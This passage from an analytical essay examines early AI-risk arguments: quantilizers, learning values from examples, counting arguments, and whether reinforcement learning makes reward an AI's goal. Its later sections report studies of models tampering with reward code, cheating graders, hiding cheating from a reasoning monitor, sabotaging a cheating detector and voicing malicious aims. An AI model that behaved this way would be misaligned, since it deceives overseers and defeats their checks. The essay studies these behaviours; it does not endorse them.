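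The proposals also assumed that designers could write the rule by which the agent chooses. An advocate of risk-averse AI, commenting on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's entry on *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Carey's method of copying the best human examples is a partial answer, but it needs enough examples in the top fraction. Developers can also approximate a quantilizer without retraining a language model, by drawing 1,000 answers from it, scoring them and picking one at random from the best ten. The guarantee is then relative to the model's usual answers, so it offers little protection if those are already dangerous.

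Some later researchers have moved away from Taylor's design. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents without a utility function. The LessWrong reading list *Mild optimization* includes a December 2025 research agenda by Roland Pihlakas, who wants to train AIs with utility functions that have diminishing returns. Diminishing returns wouldn't protect anything the functions leave out, as in the budget example.

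## What learning a goal from examples was assumed to do

If designers can't write down everything people care about, they might let a machine learn it from examples. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, based his 2001 design on this idea. His dispute with Yudkowsky is about training, which most of the early texts don't discuss, so it shows fairly directly what Yudkowsky expected a machine to learn from training.

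### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, proposed guiding machines' learning with emotions, above all love for people, instead of constraining their behaviour with laws. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the more intelligent machines had been doing.

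In the draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* accused him of contradicting himself by assuming that the AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

The charge doesn't work against the 2001 design, because the simple machines produce the recognizer and the engineers fix it in place before the intelligent machine starts work. The intelligent machine could therefore get its values from a crude recognizer, however well it plans.

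Yudkowsky's own defence was that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the right class. A computer can tell any two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels are identical, he wrote in *Magical Categories* (2008), but to classify them it must also decide which differences matter, and the photographs don't show that. He had already told Hibbard, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that more computing power wouldn't help, because a network the size of a galaxy could make the same mistake from the same examples.

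Hibbard (2006), in a later email under the same heading, replied that people broadly agree on how to classify things and clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforced its learning. By then he had given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he had proposed machines that keep learning to recognize human happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement.

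The revision removes the crude, frozen recognizer, and the charge of contradiction is stronger against a critic of the newer design. Yudkowsky thought the revision only moved the problem, because an AI might now mass-produce tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" if its concept of agreement covered them. Hibbard would say that people don't count those as agreement either, and a clever machine would know it. But as with Bensinger's genie, knowing what people mean isn't enough. The design must also use the same kind of learning to make the machine's values follow that knowledge.

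### The tank story

Yudkowsky's standard illustration was a story about the US Army that he said "might or might not be fact". Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photographs of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies all 100 of the photographs they kept back for testing. The Pentagon tries its own photographs and finds that the network does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

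The story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions of it back to the early 1990s and finds that they differ on the decade, the country, the kind of photograph and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. One person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, adds that even the earliest written versions present it as a legend or possibly apocryphal, and that nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to say what happened.

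The tank story may have started as a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. His account roughly fits a real project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published work in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. The Army valued the project enough to classify its final reports. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mentions a failure, and an earlier report from the project describes a filter that removes overall brightness.

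Documented cases are less tidy than the legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions an image classifier that recognized horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. It also reports that a car recognizer's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when researchers moved it from one collection of images to another, which is a serious loss, though the recognizer had evidently learned a good deal about cars. The legend exaggerates how completely such systems fail, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a network could fit its examples by a rule nobody intended.

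He also considered the reverse case. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs with the same labels, they would have been dismayed to find that their network had learned to detect tanks. The examples fit both purposes equally well, so a learner can't infer from them which one its makers have in mind.

### Sixteen concepts with a perfect score

A small example shows how little the labels determine. Suppose a machine describes objects by whether they are smile-shaped, whether they are alive, and whether they are larger than a coin, which allows eight kinds of object. Its trainers label four of these kinds, with a plus for "smile" and a minus for "not a smile".

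| Object | Smile shape | Alive | Larger than a coin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | yes | yes | yes | + |
| Frowning person | no | yes | yes | − |
| Boat | no | no | yes | − |
| Grain of sand | no | no | no | − |
| Smiley face on a billboard | yes | no | yes | none |
| Molecular smiley face | yes | no | no | none |
| Happy-face spider | yes | yes | no | none |
| Ant | no | yes | no | none |

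(The happy-face spider is a Hawaiian species, a few millimetres long, that often has a grinning pattern on its back.)

A concept here is a rule that answers yes or no for each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. The labels fix four of the answers and leave the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts fit every label. The molecular smiley face counts as a smile in eight of those 16.

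All sixteen concepts get four out of four examples right, so all are global optima of the training objective, like the two robots in the green-door example. Yudkowsky's objection therefore doesn't depend on the training-optimum claim, and his 2006 email suggests he didn't hold it. He described the problem as one that people run into when they use "local search techniques", which include gradient descent, for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). He expected the result to classify "most instances previously seen", not all of them.

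LessWrong's *Superexponential Conceptspace* explains that n binary features give 2ⁿ kinds of object and 2^(2ⁿ) concepts. Yudkowsky's example was a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and a learner with no preference among concepts would have to see all of them labelled to learn a concept.

He concluded that learning from examples is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". In the small example, a learner biased toward rules with the fewest features will learn "has the shape of a smile", the only one-feature rule that fits, and will therefore accept the billboard, the spider and the molecular smiley face. A learner that rejects everything except the examples labelled plus will classify all eight correctly, but with real photographs it would reject any new photograph of a smiling person.

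A network can pass a test on held-out photographs and still have learned the wrong concept. The usual statistical guarantees apply only when new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and the researchers in the legend had taken all 200 photographs in the same two kinds of weather. Yudkowsky called this problem "unpatchable", though not unsolvable. Sometimes the missing information doesn't exist when the trainers choose their labels. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whom doctors kept alive for years with severe brain damage. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether withdrawing her life support was murder, because nobody there had to think about life support.

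### From a category to an agent

In *Magical Categories*, a classifier that mistakes smiley faces for smiles becomes dangerous only when somebody connects it to an expected utility maximizer. While that agent is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it has advanced nanotechnology, it can make molecular smiley faces itself. Its programmers never corrected it about these during training because it couldn't yet make them. By the time it can, the number of smiley faces it is making far outweighs their frowns.

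As in the earlier two-plan example, the agent can go wrong with very little search, because it only has to compare being helpful with running a smiley-face factory. The classifier and the quality of its training are the same as before. The agent must be capable enough to build the factory and overcome anyone who tries to stop it, so the great strength Yudkowsky assumed belongs to the running agent.

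One commenter thought the agent would have another reason to behave well early on. If it values every smile equally, the smiles it gets from its programmers matter little compared with those it could make later, so it would please the programmers mainly to deceive them. Raising the chance of success by one in a billion is worth 100 billion smiles to an agent that might eventually make 10²⁰ smiley faces. This agent has to understand its situation and plan far ahead. Yudkowsky's agent needs neither ability, since it behaves well simply because it has no better way to get smiles.

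Yudkowsky added that a perfect recognizer of human smiles wouldn't fix the plan, because a strong enough AI would force permanent smiles on people, as in Bostrom's later example. Hibbard could fairly reply that he wanted machines to value happiness, with smiles as evidence of it. In a later email, he asked for a machine that models what makes each person happy in the long term, which is a much better target than smiles but much harder to label.

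Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, published by MIRI in 2015, considers learning from labelled examples worth trying to get right. One idea in the paper is that the system should notice where its examples leave a question open and ask its operators about it.

In the small example, each answer halves the number of concepts that fit, so four questions are enough to identify the right one. A system that learns from real images can't ask about all of them, so it has to choose its questions well. A good inductive bias lets it learn more from each answer. If the trainers say that the billboard is not a smile, the simplest concept left is "has the shape of a smile and is alive". That concept also excludes the molecular smiley face without a question about it, but it still includes the spider.

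### Whether counting predicts what networks learn

Yudkowsky's huge numbers can look like the start of a probability argument that the learner will almost certainly pick a wrong concept because so many wrong ones fit the examples. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form of this argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

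Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, though they name as their target an argument from Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming rather than Yudkowsky's. A scheming AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith observed that a very wide range of goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

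Belrose and Pope answer this argument with a parody. Far more functions memorize the training data and fail on everything else than fit the data and generalize, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so a function drawn at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would get a new one right about once in 20,000 tries, but trained networks do far better.

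A network can also learn the bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded poor performance on other data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training on the same data produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right, even though bad networks lay close by. So gradient descent doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the mistake of assuming that it does to the creationist argument that, because very few of the possible proteins work, life could not have found one by chance.

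According to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defended counting arguments by saying that he had always counted parameterizations, the settings of a network's parameters. He agreed that nobody can validly count functions. Many settings can produce the same simple function. If programs are 10 bits long, for example, a rule that needs only 3 bits leaves the other 7 free to take any value, so 2⁷ = 128 programs implement it, while only one program implements a rule that needs all 10 bits. A random choice among programs therefore favours simple rules, so counting parameterizations predicts that networks will generalize. Turner was unconvinced, because nobody understands the parameter space of large networks well enough to say how much of it leads to scheming.

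Carlsmith put more weight on what he called a hazy version of the argument, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously. Belrose and Pope think their parody works just as well against this version, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. One commenter on their essay pointed out a difference that the parody misses, which is that a network gains nothing by memorizing its sums, whereas an AI with almost any goal could decide to give the right answers during training as a means to that goal. More examples of good behaviour then can't rule out the bad goals. But this reply assumes an AI that already understands its situation and makes long-term plans, so it can't explain how training produces one.

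In the 2008 text, by contrast, the learner is a classifier with no motive to please anyone. Yudkowsky counts concepts to show that the data can't determine which one it learns, so inductive bias must. He doesn't say that the result is random. Belrose and Pope's evidence fits his argument very well, since networks that learn addition from 992 examples must have a strong bias towards rules like addition.

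Their evidence does weaken Yudkowsky's next step, from the claim that the bias might not match what people want, which follows from his argument, to the claim that it will not. He based the second claim on the complexity of human values and the strangeness of the cases that a superintelligence would create, and did not describe the biases that learning systems actually have. Since then, trained networks have learned a great many categories that programmers could not define, and have applied them sensibly to new cases. Learned categories are therefore probably wrong less often than *Magical Categories* suggests, at least for cases like those that people can already label.

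Belrose and Pope hold that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter, whatever goal we then attribute to them. For a frog that lives where most small black dots are flies, it makes no difference whether it aims at flies or at dots. This is a good answer for a system whose surroundings stay much the same, but a poor one for an agent that can fill its surroundings with dots, as the AI in the smiley-face example does with molecular smiley faces.

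They also dispute what would happen if a system searched hard for whatever its learned classifier rates highest. In their example, a hospital's planning program draws up many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not blackmail the administrator, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical records, and nothing in them would give blackmail an extreme score.

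The patient still goes untreated, so the example supports Yudkowsky's view that hard search makes a learned category fail. It weakens the step from failure to catastrophe only for programs that rate the description of a plan. Yudkowsky's agent rates plans by how many smiles it predicts they will produce, so a plan to seize more resources scores highly without resembling anything in the training data.

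### How learned goals have generalized so far

In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter cites against the counting argument, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. This resembles the tank story, except that the program was real and had learned a goal rather than a label. The experimenters corrected the program's behavior by placing the coin at random in only a couple of per cent of the training games. Countless strange rules also fit those games, yet the program learned to go for the coin.

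The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave people. The same code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

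Nobody chose those 6,000 examples to teach malice, but the model learned bad intentions towards the user, so fitting the examples didn't determine what it would learn. Adding a sentence of explanation to the examples was enough to prevent this. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* disputes a later claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs trained by methods like today's would have preferences utterly alien to ours. Betley and colleagues' result supports that objection, because the model's error followed a category that people readily recognize. But it gives less reason to expect that developers will notice which category their examples have taught.

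## Whether reinforcement learning makes reward the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system on numerical rewards for what it does, without showing it any right answers. Bostrom thought this an unpromising way to give a machine its values. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that the methods typically create a system that "seeks to maximize a reward signal", and that such a system tends towards wireheading as it becomes more intelligent. A system wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the signal was meant to reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner calls Bostrom's statement "nonsense".

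Bostrom gave his reasons in the same book. Many learning algorithms gradually build an evaluation function, which assigns values to situations or actions. His example was a program that learns backgammon by improving its estimates of how good each position is. Bostrom thought the program was only learning how useful each position is for getting reward, not acquiring new values. "Insofar as a reinforcement-learning agent can be described as having a final goal", he wrote, its goal is always to maximize future reward. He concluded that wireheading is likely in any such agent whose model of the world is good enough for it to recognize the option.

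Bostrom treated goal inheritance as almost a matter of definition, with two qualifications. "Insofar as" allows for agents with no final goal, and an agent with a poor model of the world may never think of wireheading. He said the estimates become more accurate, but not that they become perfect or that training finds the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward.

### The agents of 2011 and 2012

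Three earlier papers had described what an agent that pursues reward would do. They covered idealized agents similar to AIXI, which choose the best action by definition.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave such agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. They compared four agents:

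- A reinforcement-learning agent values reward.
- A goal-seeking agent values reaching some goal, as judged from its observations.
- A prediction-seeking agent values predicting its next observation correctly.
- A knowledge-seeking agent values information that narrows down what its environment could be.

Ring and Orseau argued that the first three agents would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent would feed itself the maximum reward, the goal-seeker would show itself that it had succeeded, and the predictor would make its observations monotonous. The knowledge-seeker has no such use for the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world. In a second setting, the environment could also read and overwrite the agent's code. Under what they considered reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that only wants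 to survive, because the box already gives it the maximum reward and all it has left to do is protect the code that receives it.

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made the more general claim that reinforcement learning in the real world can only "define agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards". People attach rewards to the things they want, but a very capable agent will find other ways to get the rewards. Dewey therefore defined a different agent, which he called a value learner. It starts out unsure which utility function is the right one and chooses the action a that maximizes

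Σ(h) P(h | a) · Σ(U) P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a possible history of the agent's interactions with the world, and U is a candidate utility function. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given the evidence in h. The formula contains no reward for the agent to seize. But the agent's designers must specify what counts as evidence about U, and if they do this badly, the agent may learn the wrong values.

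Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed another solution. His agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed, then calculates utility from the state of the modelled world instead of from its observations. In two worked examples, the agent doesn't delude itself, because tampering with its sensors doesn't improve the modelled world. Hibbard also argued that, under the usual assumptions, such an agent wouldn't choose to change its utility function. This approach is also difficult for designers, who must describe what the agent should value in a model that it hasn't yet learned.

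As with AIXI, these results concern the running agent, so evidence about gradient descent can't refute them, and they can't show that reinforcement learning produces such an agent. Dewey claimed that it does, but his claim relied on defining reinforcement-learning agents as reward maximizers.

### An action that nobody has tried

The disagreement with Turner is easier to see by comparing two ways in which reward can enter a machine. In a policy-gradient method, the machine takes an action a, receives a reward r, and the training algorithm changes the network's parameters θ:

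θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log π(a)

π(a) is the probability that the network chooses a, and η is again a small step size. The gradient gives the direction that makes a more likely, and the reward scales the size of the step. (Many versions subtract the expected reward from r, so that only better-than-expected actions become more likely.) Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992, and PPO, which developers have often used on language models, is a refinement of it.

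A planner uses reward differently. It has a model of the world, predicts what each action would lead to, and chooses

a = argmax over a of Σ(s) P(s | a) · R(s)

where s ranges over the possible outcomes and R(s) is the reward that the planner predicts for each.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for doing its task and would get 10 for seizing the reward channel, which it has never tried. If the robot is a planner and believes that an attempt would succeed with probability p and otherwise yield nothing, it expects a reward of 10p from trying, so it will try whenever p is above 0.1. It doesn't need experience of seizing the channel or an accurate estimate of p. Like the agent with two plans, it only has to think of seizing the channel and compare that with doing its task.

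The policy-gradient robot never makes this comparison. Each update depends on an action the robot took, so the reward of 10 for seizing the channel has no effect until the robot seizes it, and each reward for the task makes seizing slightly less likely. The robot could still seize the channel by accident. In the simplest network with two actions, if the chance of seizing is 1 per cent and η is 0.1, one seizure raises it to about 2.6 per cent, and a few more would make seizing the robot's usual choice. But if the chance is one in a billion per attempt, a million training attempts have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a seizure.

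A robot that always seizes the channel would average a score of 10, while one that always does the task would average 1. Seizing the channel is therefore the optimum of the training objective, and a writer who assumed that training reaches its optimum could predict wireheading without any claim about the robot's goals. Proofs that reinforcement learning reaches an optimum generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action indefinitely. That assumption fails here, and training stops at a tenth of the attainable score.

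Bostrom's backgammon learner falls between the two. In its simplest form, such a learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward for each action and corrects it after every attempt:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η · (r − Q(a))

If the estimates start at zero, Q for seizing the channel stays at zero until the robot tries it, while Q for the task approaches 1. With η at 0.5, one successful seizure raises the estimate to 5, and a robot that picks the action with the highest estimate will seize the channel from then on. Before that first seizure, the reward of 10 has no effect on the robot's behavior, as with the policy-gradient robot. Bostrom's condition about a world model matters because only a model can let the agent predict the reward from an action it has never tried.

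### Turner's objection and Bostrom's agents

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner first argued at length that training would not produce reward optimizers. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, if such an agent were rewarded for eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza when it couldn't have both. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent needn't represent reward explicitly or search for it. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses policy gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

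In his 2024 post, Turner applies the argument to Bostrom and is less careful about its limits. He writes that nobody has used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that deliberately seeks to maximize reward. He suspects that Bostrom repeated a convention. In the 1950s, control theorists reasonably spoke of minimizing cost, and by the 1990s reinforcement learning researchers were writing that the point is to maximize reward, without having studied what the trained systems pursue. The best counterargument he knows is that human brains seem to use reinforcement learning, and people often care about something closely related to their reward.

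A commenter called tailcalled replied under the post that Turner and Bostrom were discussing different kinds of reinforcement learning. Training a language model on human ratings of its answers is close to ordinary supervised learning, tailcalled argued, whereas reinforcement learning in the older sense has a system act in the world and rewards it based on the results. On this view, Bostrom's claim about the older kind is not an error just because it is false of the newer kind.

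Another participant objected that REINFORCE, in which reward only scales the updates, was already 22 years old when *Superintelligence* came out. Someone pointed out in reply that Bostrom had described learned evaluation functions, not REINFORCE. The objection is a fair criticism of the sentence Turner quotes, in which Bostrom describes what a "range of different methods" typically creates. It is less damaging to the longer passage, where Bostrom predicts wireheading only for agents with a sophisticated model of the world, because Turner's essay excludes those agents.

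Bostrom's argument still has a gap, even for agents that plan. A commenter replying to Turner noted that a planner in a reinforcement-learning system usually searches for outcomes that a learned function rates highly, and this function need not match the reward. Suppose the robot's evaluation network has seen only ordinary working days. When the planner imagines seizing the reward channel, the network has to rate a situation unlike any it has learned from. It will rate the seizure near zero if it has learned to value finished tasks, but very highly if it has learned to value a high number on the reward counter. Either network would have fitted the training data perfectly, as in the green-door example. The commenter concluded that such an AI might or might not try to wirehead, whereas under Bostrom's assumptions it certainly would.

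According to the same reply, learned values could include rules and norms that are hard to write into a reward function, but they are also harder to reason about, and an agent trained on short-term rewards could end up with long-term aims.

### AIXI, AlphaZero and direct search

Other commenters objected that some systems do aim at reward. One distinguished direct from amortised optimization. A direct optimizer searches for a high-scoring action each time it chooses. An amortised optimizer is trained in advance, and then responds quickly using habits that scored well in the past. AIXI is purely direct, and a network trained by policy gradients is purely amortised. The commenter expected future systems to combine the two, and thought most of the danger would come from those systems rather than from scaling up models that only generate text.

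Turner agreed that AIXI maximizes reward in theory, but he called even its computable version a bad use of computing power. He said direct optimization had not worked at scale and asked why anyone expected this to change. He would call a planning agent reward-driven only if it is effective and gets most of its optimization from the search rather than from the learned evaluation.

The test case was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, a tree search uses the network to look ahead, and the search results then train the network. Turner argued that the combined system doesn't directly optimize reward, because the network plays extremely well on its own. He thought the system might instead pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. His opponent replied that the network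 only stores earlier search results, and that with enough search the program would follow every line of play to the end of the game, so errors in the network's evaluations would no longer matter. Related programs also sometimes gave up territory in Go when they were ahead, because their reward depended on winning and not on the margin.

Measurements on a closely related program support part of each position. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero rated the network alone at 3,055 on the Elo scale and the network with search at 5,185. The network alone was about as strong as the program that had beaten the European Go champion two years earlier, so Turner is right about its quality. But with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would be expected to beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Elo ratings don't settle whether search supplies "most" of the optimization, because that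 depends on how one measures optimization. The argument about unlimited search doesn't settle it either, since no computer can search Go to the end.

Neither answer would have much bearing on wireheading. AlphaZero's search applies the rules of the game to simulated positions to work out who has won, and no legal move in Go alters the computer that keeps the score. In this respect it is like Hibbard's agent, whose utility depends on the modelled world. A system can therefore pursue the outcome its training rewarded very hard without pursuing the reward signal itself.

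### Falling short of the optimum

One commenter thought Bostrom's actual mistake was to confuse "optimized for" with "optimal for". Training adjusts a policy towards higher reward, but the adjusted policy won't necessarily wirehead, even though wireheading would earn more reward than anything seen in training. The commenter remembered many people making this mistake around 2017. Some of them studied ideal agents because they expected to stay confused about real agents until they understood ideal ones, and others took AlphaGo, which searches for good moves, as a model of future AI.

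The untried seizure shows that it is a mistake to infer that training will find wireheading because wireheading earns the most reward. But Bostrom didn't make that inference in his passage. He argued that the agent already wants reward and will probably wirehead once its model of the world shows it how. Turner therefore targets the right step when he objects that reward only scales the updates, because he is denying that the agent wants reward in the first place. Showing that training misses the optimum would not refute Bostrom's argument, since a mediocre planner that wants reward can still see that a reward of 10 is more than a reward of 1.

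A later commenter under Turner's post grants that deep learning often settles on a policy that earns less reward than the best one, but argues that errors in training are unlikely to make a system safe if it would be dangerous even when training works as intended. The commenter compares expecting such errors to make it safe to expecting a rocket to reach the moon because the equations used to aim it leave out some errors.

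Another commenter partly disagreed, describing a robot that understands how to seize its reward channel before it has ever done so. The robot avoids seizing it because the experience would change what it wants, which is also why many people avoid addictive drugs. Since it never gets the reward of 10, training never teaches it to want that reward. The robot's failure to adopt the reward as a goal would then offset the flaw in the reward function. The first commenter answered that this replaces one failure with another, because nothing in the scenario makes the robot want what people want.

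Both seem to be right, but about different conclusions. The drug example is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's conclusion that any agent that can foresee wireheading is likely to do it, but the rocket example is a good reason not to conclude from this that such agents are safe. A robot that ignores its reward channel and covers the planet with half-finished tasks would be evidence against Bostrom's conclusion, but it would be no less dangerous.

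Turner's post excludes systems that people deliberately train to be agents. When a commenter asked about training powerful AIs for a very long time on tasks judged by their outcomes, until they learn to pursue goals in many circumstances, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. He wrote, "You train for agency, you might well get agency", though he didn't think it would lead to catastrophe by default. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning a standard part of training, so the case he excluded has become much more common.

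He also cited the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was essential to GPT-4 as we know it, as evidence that Bostrom had dismissed a promising method. That success is good evidence that the method has been useful so far. But Bostrom predicted trouble "when the system becomes more intelligent", so a helpful GPT-4 is compatible with his prediction.

### Models that reason about their graders

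Language models have weakened one of Turner's arguments. He argued in 2022 that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, when it would not yet have learned anything about reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and misbehaving AIs before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since withdrawn the argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. In the robot's case, a model that can think of seizing the channel is much more likely to try it, and success would then reinforce the thinking as well as the action.

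*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested directly whether a model would tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered the code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Turner counts the low rate as evidence for his view. The experiment also shows that rewarding less serious cheating can make a model slightly more likely to tamper with its reward.

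Much more often, models cheat on the task without tampering with the reward mechanism. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. The model could read the full scoring code in the first set, which probably explains most of the difference. Asked to make a program faster, o3 searched the computer's memory of running functions for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

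So o3's cheating wasn't caused by misunderstanding the request. But the result doesn't show that reward was its goal, because METR was testing a finished model, whose parameters don't change with its test score. The cheating also doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which requires a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. On these tasks, honest work would have earned a score too.

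A model's written reasoning can help identify its aim. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned during reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by skipping them or by ending the program before they could fail. It often wrote down its plan first. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one given only the actions and outputs. When the researchers penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers who train against suspicious reasoning may therefore lose their best evidence of a model's aim.

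Turner points out that even a model that writes openly about getting a higher reward might be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating what it has read about AIs, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake. Only the last of these would confirm what Bostrom wrote.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report a result that fits poorly with the idea that a model simply adopts its reward as a goal. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations that had nothing to do with its score. When asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In another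 version of the training, the researchers told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated just as readily and received the same rewards, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

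## What the texts said about evolution and automated search

Of everything the early authors discussed, evolution is closest to modern training, such as rewarding language models for passing coding tests. In both, an outer process changes the system according to a score, and nobody writes the system's goals. Biologists knew long before such training that evolution could select creatures by one standard and produce creatures that wanted something else. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, yet most animals have no concept of descendants, and many people who understand the concept don't want any.

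The title of Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) comes from a 1992 chapter by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Fitness here means success in passing on genes, and an adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors do so. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the chapter at greater length, including its explanation that selection can't fit an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in.

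Yudkowsky used the taste bud as an example. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat were more likely to survive and have children, so the liking spread over thousands of generations. The taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make people want more food like what they just ate. Nothing in it refers to children or genes. That hardly mattered while sugar was scarce, but where chocolate is cheap, the same taste bud, working as before, leads people to overeat, which may leave them with fewer children. Yudkowsky noted that a person who deliberately set out to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

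This can happen even if selection works perfectly. Suppose that, where sugar is scarce, one kind of creature eats whatever tastes sweet, and another works out which food will lead to the most descendants. Both choose the same food, but the second kind has 1 per cent fewer offspring because of its larger brain. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the second will make up less than 1 per cent of the population after 500 generations. A search that always picked the higher-scoring creature would pick the one that doesn't care about descendants.

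One reader objected that this was like calling Deep Blue an instruction-executer instead of a program that seeks good chess positions. Both descriptions are true of Deep Blue, because it executes instructions that compare positions by their value. A taste bud doesn't compare anything by how many descendants it would produce, so only the first description fits it.

The essay belongs to a series on evolutionary psychology and doesn't mention AI, so it isn't a forecast about trained machines. But it denies goal inheritance in the best-known case of a mind built by an outer process, which makes it hard to believe that Yudkowsky took goal inheritance for granted. It also fits badly with his and his colleagues' 2010 claim that selection among AIs would favour values that maximize reproductive fitness. They could defend the later claim by arguing that circumstances might change quickly. In the example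 above, the calculating creatures would win if sweetness misled the others so often that they lost more than 1 per cent of their offspring. The 2007 essay gives no reason to assume this would happen.

### Breeding a mind by its test scores

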